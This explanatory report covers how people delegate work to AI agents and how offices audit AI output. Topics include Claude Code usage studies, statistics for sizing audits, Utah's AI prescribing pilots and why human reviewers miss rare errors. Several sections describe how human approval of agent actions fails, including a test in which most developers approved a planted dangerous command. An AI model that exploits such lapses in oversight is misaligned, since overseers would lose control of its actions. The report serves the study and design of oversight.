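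An office about to upgrade its AI can look for the same pattern. For a few weeks before and after the upgrade, it can record how often each person does the task by hand, corrects the AI's work, or approves it without opening it, and compare the quality of the finished work. It can watch most closely the people who did the work well themselves before the upgrade and then began to delegate.

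## How people divide work with AI agents in practice

An office would have to start keeping records to learn who does a task by hand, who checks the AI's work and who approves it without reading it, but millions of such records already exist for agents that write software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several analyses of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. The data come from the company's own product and customers, so the findings may not hold for other agents or other kinds of work.

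### How a session with an agent runs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code, using other software or messaging other agents. An agent can write and install a new checkout page for an online shop, whereas the owner would have to install a page written by a chatbot without tools.

Suppose she asks a coding agent to let customers enter a discount code. The agent reads the shop's files, changes three of them, runs a test, fixes what failed and reports that it has finished. Everything from her request to that report is one turn, and each step within it is an action. The settings determine whether the agent asks her permission before steps that could do damage. She can interrupt it at any point. When it stops, she can accept the result or send another request, which begins a new turn.

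Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on the developers' own projects and asked them to draw how they supervise the agents. The researchers identified seven stages: planning the work, monitoring the agent, waiting for it, reviewing the result, teaching the agent what to do differently, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable material such as standing instructions. Developers do the agent's job themselves only when they fix things by hand.

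### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, with around ten actions in each. The researchers separated planning decisions (what to do, how to approach it, what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For example, a shop owner might decide that customers can use one discount code per order, while the agent decides where to store the codes.

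Claude took more actions per turn when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

People who knew more about the task also set off longer chains of work and succeeded more often. Expertise here means knowledge of the specific task. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a script must enforce, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

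| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions per request** | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| **Words of output per request** | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
| **Verified success** | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| **At least partial success** | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| **Verified success after running into trouble** | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| **Gave up after running into trouble** | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

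Most of the gain in success came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most of the benefit. A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

The first two rows of the table overstate the effect of expertise on the length of the agent's work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that comes to about 41% more, compared with 140% in the raw figures. Much of the raw gap therefore reflects what experts work on and which models they use.

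### What a model can and cannot tell from a transcript

All these figures depend on a model's interpretation of the session transcripts. For each session, the model listed the meaningful decisions, sorted them into planning and execution, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Similar classifiers rated the user's expertise and assessed whether she had achieved her goal. A session counted as a "verified" success only if the model also found concrete evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to the project or the user's explicit confirmation.

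Anthropic compared some of the labels with automatic logs, and more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or changing code did contain changed code. This supports the labels for types of work, but it cannot confirm who made a decision, because the logs record only what happened to the files. If Claude proposes a plan and the user types "fine", a reader cannot tell from the transcript whether she made the decision or accepted Claude's without much thought. The shares also count every decision equally, so the 30% of planning decisions that Claude made could include the most important one in a session.

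The link between expertise and success may partly result from how they were measured. The model counted what users asked Claude to verify as a sign of expertise and passing tests as evidence of success, so someone who asks for tests can score higher on both. That overlap cannot easily explain why novices also fell behind on partial success, which did not require hard evidence such as passing tests, though both ratings still came from the same transcripts. The researchers also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards, and they left out sessions that run without a person present, which make up a substantial share of activity.

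### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files, but users could switch to full automatic approval. In the February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

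Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures don't show that the same people changed their habits. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published its results in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings steer beginners towards approving each step.

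Interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching closely. If users interrupt 9% of turns and each turn contains ten actions, they interrupt about once every 110 actions. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Counting interruptions leaves out how people respond after the agent stops. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with various coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Developers using Claude Code interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of requests they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did this about as often in sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code, so people still judge the agent's work when they write little code themselves.

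They did not object to every problem. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when agents had written at least 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to lax checking.

The two sources differ on how often agents ask for help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that agents asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted them. The developers they studied were a small group of early adopters, but an organisation still shouldn't count on an agent to stop whenever it is unsure.

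### Is this less care or a different kind?

When Claude Code asks for approval step by step, users accept 93% of permission prompts and stop paying close attention to what they approve, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

If 97 of 100 approval prompts are for harmless steps, a perfectly careful user accepts 97. A high acceptance rate therefore does not prove carelessness, just as a high agreement rate does not prove reliance. Better evidence of carelessness comes from a test, described in a later section, in which most people approved a planted dangerous command.

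People examine plans more closely than individual permission requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of that difference must come from the plans themselves, since a plan contains more to disagree with than a command to list some files. But the difference also fits the division of decisions described above, in which people keep most of the planning and leave the execution to the agent.

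*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked them separately about checking code and approving actions. About 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of less careful reviewers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

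Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without checking them closely, and they did not use more safeguards. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent developers in general, but respondents had little reason to report bad habits they didn't have.

The evidence suggests that people supervise plans and finished code but pay less attention to the individual steps. This approach works well when a mistake shows up in the result and someone can undo it. It fails when an agent deletes customer records or sends a password to an outside website, because the finished code may still look perfect. Anthropic points out that software is an unusually favourable case because people can test it before they release it. A lawyer who has an agent draft a contract may need as much expertise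 to check it as to write it.

Asking people to approve every action would do little good if they stop reading the prompts. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its service for outside developers are irreversible, so people could review those more carefully if they saw only those. In August 2026 the company began to make an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic published the 97% figure to argue for this change, and it describes an arrangement that many users no longer have.

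### Making advertisements with an AI or a human partner

Usage records have no comparison group, so they can't show how people would have divided the same work with a colleague. Ju and Aral (2025) made that comparison in *Collaborating with AI Agents*. In October 2024 they randomly assigned 2,234 people either a human partner or an AI agent, without telling them which. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could write text, choose or generate images, and send messages on a shared screen. The agent ran on GPT-4o and could do everything a person could except submit an advertisement.

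| | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of the text work done by the partner** | 50% | 58% |
| **Advertisements per person** | – | 50% more |
| **Messages sent per person** | – | 56% more |
| **Direct edits to the text** | – | 73% fewer |
| **Text quality, on a seven-point scale** | – | 0.32 higher |
| **Image quality, on a seven-point scale** | – | 0.14 lower |

People with an AI partner wrote less and gave more instructions. But comparing the agent's 58% share with the 50% in human pairs requires care. The human average has to be 50%, because each person does whatever the other leaves undone. Ju and Aral call the agent's whole share delegation, although some of it may be text that nobody asked for, because the software prompted the agent every ten seconds to consider acting.

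People with an AI partner produced more per person than people in human pairs, partly because a human pair's output is divided between two people. The published totals work out to roughly 5.8 advertisements for each person with an AI partner and about 3.8 for each person in a human pair, so a human pair made more in total, nearly eight. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each submission, which took time, while the agent had no part in submitting.

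The experiment showed that an AI partner could partly replace a second person. It did not include people working alone, so it can't show whether people did better with the agent than they would have alone.

Independent raters liked the text of the human–AI advertisements more and the images less, and thought they were equally likely to click on either group's advertisements. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, the two groups performed about equally well. Advertisements with higher-rated text had higher click rates and were read for longer, but the effect was small. The researchers estimated that the better text in human–AI advertisements raised the click rate by about 1%. The weakness with images may be out of date, since GPT-4o has long had successors.

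Advertisements made with the AI were also more alike. Ju and Aral turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far it lay from the average of its group. Texts from human–AI pairs lay closer to their average, and people who left more of the writing to the agent produced more typical texts. Some of the similarity comes from the experiment's design, because everyone in the AI group worked with the same model under the same instructions, while the human partners were hundreds of different people. An employer whose whole staff uses one model is in a similar position. This may be a serious drawback for a company that wants twenty different ideas to test, though it matters little if the company needs only one good advertisement.

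### Work that used to go to a colleague

Some workers have already replaced a human helper with AI for particular tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, drawn from a panel designed to represent the population. Asked about ten common tasks, 20% of respondents said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. Some 7.1% of respondents had moved data analysis to AI in this way, 5.7% had moved document reading, and 5.3% had moved record-keeping.

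The survey covered AI in general, including chatbots as well as agents. It doesn't show that anyone lost a job, since a colleague who no longer prepares the monthly figures may have moved to other work. AI usually did only part of a task. Even in software design, where people used AI most, only 10% of the workers who do this task said AI did all or nearly all of it.

Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, and only 6% with none. Light editing could mean that the output was good or that workers didn't look closely. The small share used unchanged suggests that workers at least opened most outputs, but someone can correct a greeting without checking the figures.

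Workers reported saving time on 53% of tasks where AI did most or all of the work, compared with 37% of tasks where it did part. About one in six tasks took longer than before, regardless of how much of the work AI did. Epoch AI notes that people may hand over more when they are in a hurry or when the task suits AI, so the figures do not show that handing over more would save time on any given task.

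### Believing AI can do a job and giving it the job

A manager may think an AI system is good at a task and still not want to hand the task over. *The Hiring at Top Startups Study (2025)* (Colaiacovo, 2025) is a registered survey experiment that measures this belief and this preference separately. Start-up founders estimate what share of customer enquiries AI will be able to handle at least as well as a skilled person. They then imagine their firm in 18 months and say how likely they are to give an enquiry to a person alone, a person working with AI, or AI alone. Next, each founder sees accurate information about AI's abilities, randomly selected to be encouraging or discouraging, and can revise both answers.

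In *Delegating to AI* (June 2026), Colaiacovo and Koning studied 199 founders of North American technology firms. The founders rated each option separately, and on average gave a 74% chance of using a person with AI, 42% for a person alone and 39% for AI alone. Compared with discouraging information, encouraging information raised their estimates of AI's ability by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to use AI alone by about 4 points. But founders with similar beliefs about AI's ability differed widely in what they would hand over to it.

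That variation doesn't necessarily mean that some founders were unreasonable. Suppose two founders both think AI can match a skilled person on half of all enquiries. One can sort out the easy half automatically, and her customers forgive an occasional bad answer, so she has good reason to delegate. The other can't tell in advance which enquiries will go wrong and could lose a large client over one of them, which is a good reason to keep a person on every enquiry. The experiment recorded only intentions. Most of these founders also sold products with AI in them, so managers elsewhere may be more reluctant to delegate.

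Developers who use coding agents vary in a similar way. Wu and colleagues analysed how much autonomy developers gave their agents across 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work for 2%. The remaining 70% could reflect how each developer treats particular kinds of work, or measurement error. An office that leaves the choice to its staff should expect two people with the same job and the same agent to give it very different amounts of autonomy. The office therefore has to specify any tasks that need a person's attention regardless of who does them.

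## Auditing AI output: how many cases to check and which

An office that lets AI finish some work without a person's review still needs to know how often the results are wrong. Checking every case would use up much of the time the AI saves, so the office has to choose how many to check and which ones.

### Estimating errors and correcting them

Checking work before release allows staff to correct individual mistakes, while an audit uses a sample of finished work to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose an AI drafts 2,000 replies to customers each month, and 60 of them contain a mistake. If staff read every draft before it goes out and catch 80% of the mistakes, 12 still reach customers. If they instead read 200 randomly chosen replies after sending, they find about five mistakes at the same catch rate, but customers have already received all 60. At two minutes per reply, reading every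 draft takes about 67 hours a month and the audit takes less than seven.

Finding five mistakes in 200 replies suggests that between about 1% and 6% of all replies contain a mistake that staff would recognise. The office can use that estimate to decide whether to keep sending replies unread. An audit alone is enough only when someone can correct a mistake afterwards. The office can easily correct a wrong opening time in an email, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

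Checks before release can also serve as an audit if staff record every correction they make. An office that already reads every draft can therefore estimate the AI's error rate with almost no extra work before it decides to read fewer.

### The rule of three

An audit can find no errors even when the tool makes some. If a tool is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tool that is wrong 3% of the time would pass 100 random checks about 5% of the time, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05. After 100 random checks with no errors, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%.

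The same calculation for other sample sizes gives the rule of three. If *n* random cases contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the sample contains even a few errors, the bound is much higher.

| Errors found | Upper bound after 100 checks | Upper bound after 500 checks |
|---|---|---|
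| **0** | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| **1** | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| **2** | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| **5** | 10.2% | 2.1% |

The bound depends on the number of cases checked and hardly at all on the total number of cases. A hundred checks that find no errors give the same 3% bound whether the office sent 2,000 replies or two million.

The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she catches only 80% of them, the bound after 100 clean checks rises from 3% to about 3.75%, so an office also needs to test its auditors.

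### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah let an AI system write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla Health, the company behind the system, offers the service to adults with mild to moderate acne, who fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes each stage of the review.

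| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Upper bound if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| **2** | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| **3** | Everyone after that | A 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | Depends on the number of patients |

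The 0.6% bound is based on all 500 patients together. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second stage at roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600 and lower the bound to 0.5%. In the third stage, a month with 1,000 prescriptions would provide 100 checks, enough to bound that month's error rate at 3% if the sample is random and the checks find no errors.

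Nolla doesn't need a clean record to move on. According to ABC News, it needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. (Some disagreements will be matters of taste, since two dermatologists may prefer different creams.)

Requiring no serious adverse events is a weak test of the AI in the first stage, because physicians approve each prescription before anyone uses it. A good record there shows that the AI and two physicians together are safe. The physicians' corrections are better evidence of what the AI would have done alone.

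Even 500 clean cases are little evidence against rare, severe harm. If one prescription in 10,000 caused a serious reaction, a sample of 500 patients would have a 95% chance of including no such reactions. An auditor would need 30,000 clean cases to put an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the rate. That is a good reason to start with acne creams, and to review every reported side effect instead of waiting for one to appear in a sample.

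The bound also applies only to cases like those the physicians reviewed. The first patients to download a new app may be younger or healthier than later ones, and an update to the AI could change its error rate. KSL reports that Nolla hopes eventually to treat patients as young as 13, and finding no errors in adult cases would not establish the error rate for these younger patients.

Physicians may also share the AI's errors. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, a physician who reads the same questionnaire as the AI will approve the same unsuitable cream. Reviewing more questionnaires won't reveal this kind of mistake, but phoning even 20 patients and taking their histories again might.

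An earlier pilot in Utah shows why the definition of agreement matters. The state lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The website Human Progress quotes a summary of the first results, in which at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. This standard is lenient, because if each physician had independently rejected 17% of the renewals, both would have rejected only about 3%, and the result would still have been 97%.

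Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) grants Nolla twelve months of relief from certain rules and states that the relief is not an endorsement of the technology.

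### Spreading a fixed budget across tasks

Most offices use AI for several tasks and can make only so many checks in total. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide those checks among the tasks. It combines cheap AI predictions with a limited number of human judgements to estimate an average for each task, such as the share of complaints that are about late delivery.

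Each task has an importance, a cost per check and a difficulty. Difficulty is how much the human judgements still vary after the office has made the best use of the AI's predictions. In a simple audit that marks each output right or wrong, it is *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the error rate. Difficulty is about 0.01 at a 1% error rate and 0.16 at a 20% error rate.

The quantity to keep small is the total error, the sum over all tasks of:

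Importance × difficulty ÷ number of checks

The best division follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for surveys. It gives each task a number of checks proportional to:

√(importance × difficulty ÷ cost)

Suppose an office has 500 checks to divide between two equally important tasks, with difficulties of 0.01 and 0.16 and the same cost per check. The checks should be divided in proportion to the square roots of the difficulties, which are 0.1 and 0.4, so the first task should get 100 checks and the second 400.

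| How the office divides 500 checks | Easy task | Difficult task | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evenly** | 250 | 250 | 0.00068 |
| **In proportion to difficulty** | 29 | 471 | 0.00068 |
| **In proportion to the square root of difficulty** | 100 | 400 | 0.00050 |

The difficult task is 16 times as difficult as the easy one, but the office should give it only four times as many checks. Each extra check on a task helps less than the one before, so the best split is the one at which an extra check would reduce the total error equally on either task. With 250 checks on each, one more check on the difficult task reduces the total error 16 times as much as one more on the easy task. With 400 on the difficult task and 100 on the easy one, the two reductions are equal. Giving the difficult task 16 times as many checks works no better than an even split.

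The number of checks a task gets should also rise with the square root of how much its mistakes matter and fall with the square root of the cost per check. If a check on the difficult task cost four times as much, that task should get only twice as many checks as the easy one. If mistakes in the easy task mattered four times as much, the ratio of its checks to the difficult task's would double.

The rule makes estimates more precise, which is a different aim from catching as many errors as possible. An error rate of 95% is as easy to estimate as one of 5%, so tasks with those rates count as equally difficult under the rule. Someone who wants to correct mistakes should start with the task that the AI gets wrong 95% of the time.

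### Learning which tasks are difficult

An office rarely knows the difficulties in advance. It could run a pilot to estimate them, but Ye and colleagues' method estimates them from the same checks it is allocating.

1. Check a few cases from every task. Ye and colleagues used three.
2. Estimate each task's difficulty from the checks so far, and add a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as the task gets more checks.
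3. Work out where one more check would do the most good for its cost, which is the task with the highest value of importance × (difficulty + margin) ÷ (cost × checks²).
4. Check a case from that task, update the estimate and repeat until the budget runs out.

The margin protects against lucky early results. A task with a 20% error rate has about an even chance of showing no errors in its first three checks. If it shows none, its estimated difficulty will be zero, and without the margin the office would never check it again. An office that works through a daily queue can update the estimates once a day.

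In simulations with 100 tasks and 2,000 checks, the method's total error was 3.4% above the lowest possible, compared with 36.4% when the checks were split evenly. The gain was much smaller on real data. Ye and colleagues tested the method on 68 survey questions, using GPT-4.1-mini to predict how each respondent would answer. With 2,000 or more human answers, the method matched the accuracy of an even split while using 2.5% to 4.5% fewer answers.

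Below about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question, the even split was more accurate. When the early answers to a yes-or-no question were nearly all the same by chance, the method classified the question as easy and shifted to others while its estimate was still poor. An office with a few dozen checks per task and no strong reason to think the tasks differ can therefore divide the checks evenly and lose little accuracy.

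### Deciding which outputs can skip review

An office may also want to stop reviewing some outputs altogether, provided few of them are wrong. A cut-off based on an AI's confidence doesn't guarantee a low error rate by itself. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) adds a statistical test that a cut-off has to pass before it is used.

In a common arrangement, one model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and suggests improvements. The first model then revises its answer, and this repeats for up to ten rounds. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. If an answer reaches the minimum score within that limit, it is released without human review. Otherwise, a human expert does the task.

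Before the office uses any rule, experts judge a set of answers that the rules would have released. For each rule, the method calculates the chance that the experts would find so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit the office has chosen. It approves a rule only if that chance is very small, and picks the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule is approved, experts continue to do all the work.

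The test has to be stricter when it covers many rules, because a bad rule may pass by luck. Cho and Sun tested 30 rules against a 5% error limit and accepted a 10% risk of approving a bad one. A single rule tested alone would have needed 45 relevant answers without an error to pass. When 30 rules are tested, a rule that allows all ten rounds needs 88 if no other rule has passed yet.

Cho and Sun's case study used 8,495 questions about companies' financial reports. gpt-5.4-mini wrote the answers and the stronger gpt-6-luna verified them. After ten rounds, 11% of the answers were still wrong, so releasing everything would have broken the error limit. They repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of expert judgements and tested the chosen rules on 1,000 other questions. They also tried releasing an answer after several high scores in a row, without any expert judgements.

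| How answers qualified for release | Released without review | Wrong among those released |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested rule, 1,000 expert judgements** | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| **Tested rule, 5,000 expert judgements** | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| **Three scores in a row of at least 0.90** | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| **Five scores in a row of at least 0.95** | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| **Three scores in a row of 1.00** | 1.30% | 0% |

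The first two rows differ in the number of judgements, not in the quality of the AI. The same rule, which released an answer as soon as it got a perfect score, passed the test in 3 of 30 attempts with 1,000 judgements and in 29 of 30 with 5,000. Whenever it passed, it released answers to 25% of the questions. An office that ran the procedure once with 1,000 judgements would most likely have automated nothing, although a safe rule was available.

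The experts spent much of their effort judging answers accepted by rules that were too lax. Only about one judgement in eight was of an answer with a perfect score. If Cho and Sun had tested only the rule that accepts perfect scores, a test with about 160 judgements would have approved it roughly 95% of the time, assuming its true error rate is 1.2%. They could not have known beforehand which rule to test, but an office that tries one or two strict rules first may save its experts a lot of work.

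The number of judgements needed also grows steeply as a rule's error rate gets closer to the limit. In a simulation, reliably finding and approving a suitable rule took 600 judgements when its error rate was five percentage points below the limit and 16,300 when it was one point below. Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this growth. On 1,676 of the harder financial questions, even 800 judgements never led to approval under the 5% limit, although only about 1.5% of the answers released by the perfect-score rule were wrong.

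Whether the effort saves time overall depends on the volume of questions. If judging an answer takes as long as writing one, an office that made 5,000 judgements to automate a quarter of its work would recover that time after about 20,000 further questions. An office that already reviews every answer can collect the judgements as it goes.

No financial experts took part in the case study. Cho and Sun marked the answers with the benchmark's own grading program and an updated one, then checked the results against the reports with help from an AI coding tool. Real experts may disagree with one another more often. The guarantee lapses if the office changes either model or starts to receive different questions. It also limits only the average error rate, so the rate for one kind of question could be much higher than for the rest.

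### Choosing which cases to check

Within a task, an auditor can pick cases at random, pick those that look risky, or pick those on which a second AI gives a different answer. Suppose an AI has decided 10,000 claims and got 200 wrong, and the office can check 500 of them. The 1,000 claims that look riskiest contain 120 of the errors. The second AI gives a different answer on 600 claims, which contain 150 of the errors.

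| Where the 500 checks go | Errors found | Error rate among checked claims | Errors it could never find |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random claims** | 10 | 2% | 0 |
| **The 1,000 riskiest claims** | 60 | 12% | 80 |
| **The 600 disagreements** | 125 | 25% | 50 |

These numbers are invented, and targeted checks would find fewer errors with a poor risk score or a second model much like the first. Targeted checks generally find more errors than random ones, but only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. A manager who read that 25% of audited claims were wrong might shut down a system that is right 98% of the time.

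Risk should include the cost of a mistake as well as its likelihood. A £200 claim with a 10% chance of being wrong puts £20 at stake on average, while a £10,000 claim with a 1% chance puts £100 at stake. If both cost the same to check, the £10,000 claim should be checked first.

Auditors can use disagreement between models to choose cases without knowing in advance what makes a case risky, but it cannot reveal errors that both models make. In the financial case study, the verifier was a different and stronger model than the writer, yet nearly 6% of the answers it scored at least 0.95 five times in a row were wrong. An office that audited only the answers its verifier scored low would have missed these errors.

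Some checks therefore have to remain random, even though most of them find nothing. They are the only protection against mistakes that neither the risk score nor the second model was built to detect, and they show when a risk score is out of date. One method that Ye and colleagues tested picked tasks at random less and less often. It rarely returned to tasks that it had wrongly classified as easy, so its total error stayed about 3.5% above the lowest possible, however many more labels it collected.

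How many random checks to keep depends on how much the office needs to know about the 9,400 claims that look safe because the models agree. If it checks 400 disagreements and a random 100 of the 9,400, it finds about 100 errors, but even if those 100 random claims contain no errors, there could still be about 280 among the 9,400. If it checks 200 disagreements and a random 300 of the 9,400, it finds only about 50 errors and leaves about 100 among the disagreements, but finding no errors in the 300 would limit the number among the 9,400 to about 94.

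The office can still estimate the overall error rate from an uneven sample if every claim had a known chance of selection. Suppose it checks 400 of the 1,000 riskiest claims and 100 of the other 9,000. Each error found among the risky claims counts as 2.5 errors, and each error found among the others counts as 90. One unexpected error in the second group changes the estimate a lot, so the office should check more of those claims before acting on the result.

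## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how often people notice when an AI agent asks them to approve a dangerous step. The company hired 1,053 developers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The developers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the developer approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

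Only 143 of the developers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was comparing people with its own product, which it was making the default. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that asking people to approve every few steps won't keep them safe, but wants independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

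The developers may have taken less care than usual because they had no project of their own to protect, or more care because they knew about the evaluation. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the developers or the checker refused in the test. This omission matters most for the checker's score, since a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. People are unlikely to refuse too many commands, since they accept about 97% of prompts in ordinary use.

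Developers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit may explain the drop, but each developer saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The developers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Professionals can miss most errors even in their own field. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that the researchers had planted. If an office's auditors missed that many errors, its estimate of its error rate would be far too low.

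### Why people miss rare errors

Dangerous commands are rare among permission prompts, and rarity itself makes things easier to miss. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

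*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted stronger evidence before they reported one, but they did not become detectably worse at telling targets from everything else.

Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 AI decisions, of which 10 are wrong, and reports those that raise her suspicion above some threshold. The table compares two thresholds for the same clerk. It uses the standard model from signal detection theory, in which her suspicion follows one bell curve for right decisions and another for wrong ones. Here the average for wrong decisions is two standard deviations higher.

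| Her threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Midway between the two averages** | 8.4 | 1.6 | 157 |
| **One standard deviation stricter** | 5.0 | 5.0 | 23 |

The stricter threshold avoids about 135 false alarms but misses 3.4 more errors. That is a sensible trade unless a missed error does more than about 40 times as much harm as a false alarm. In fraud, medicine or security it may well do so, and then the office has to counteract the clerk's habit of using the stricter threshold, even though that habit works well in most cases.

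Caruso and colleagues detected no difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because most of this feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect may be smaller than the published average.

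Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51% of those images on average, and a majority vote missed even more. Similarly, if three clerks each independently catch 40% of errors, a majority vote will catch only 35%. Acting whenever any clerk flags an error would catch 78%, but the office would also have to deal with every clerk's false alarms.

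*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped, and these also produced more false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that dividing rewards unequally between targets also helped people find rare ones, but prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

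Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. Reading a claims file takes longer and involves more reasoning than looking at a picture, so the effect could be weaker or stronger there.

### False threats in airport screening

Airport screeners face an extreme version of the problem because almost no bags contain a bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one.

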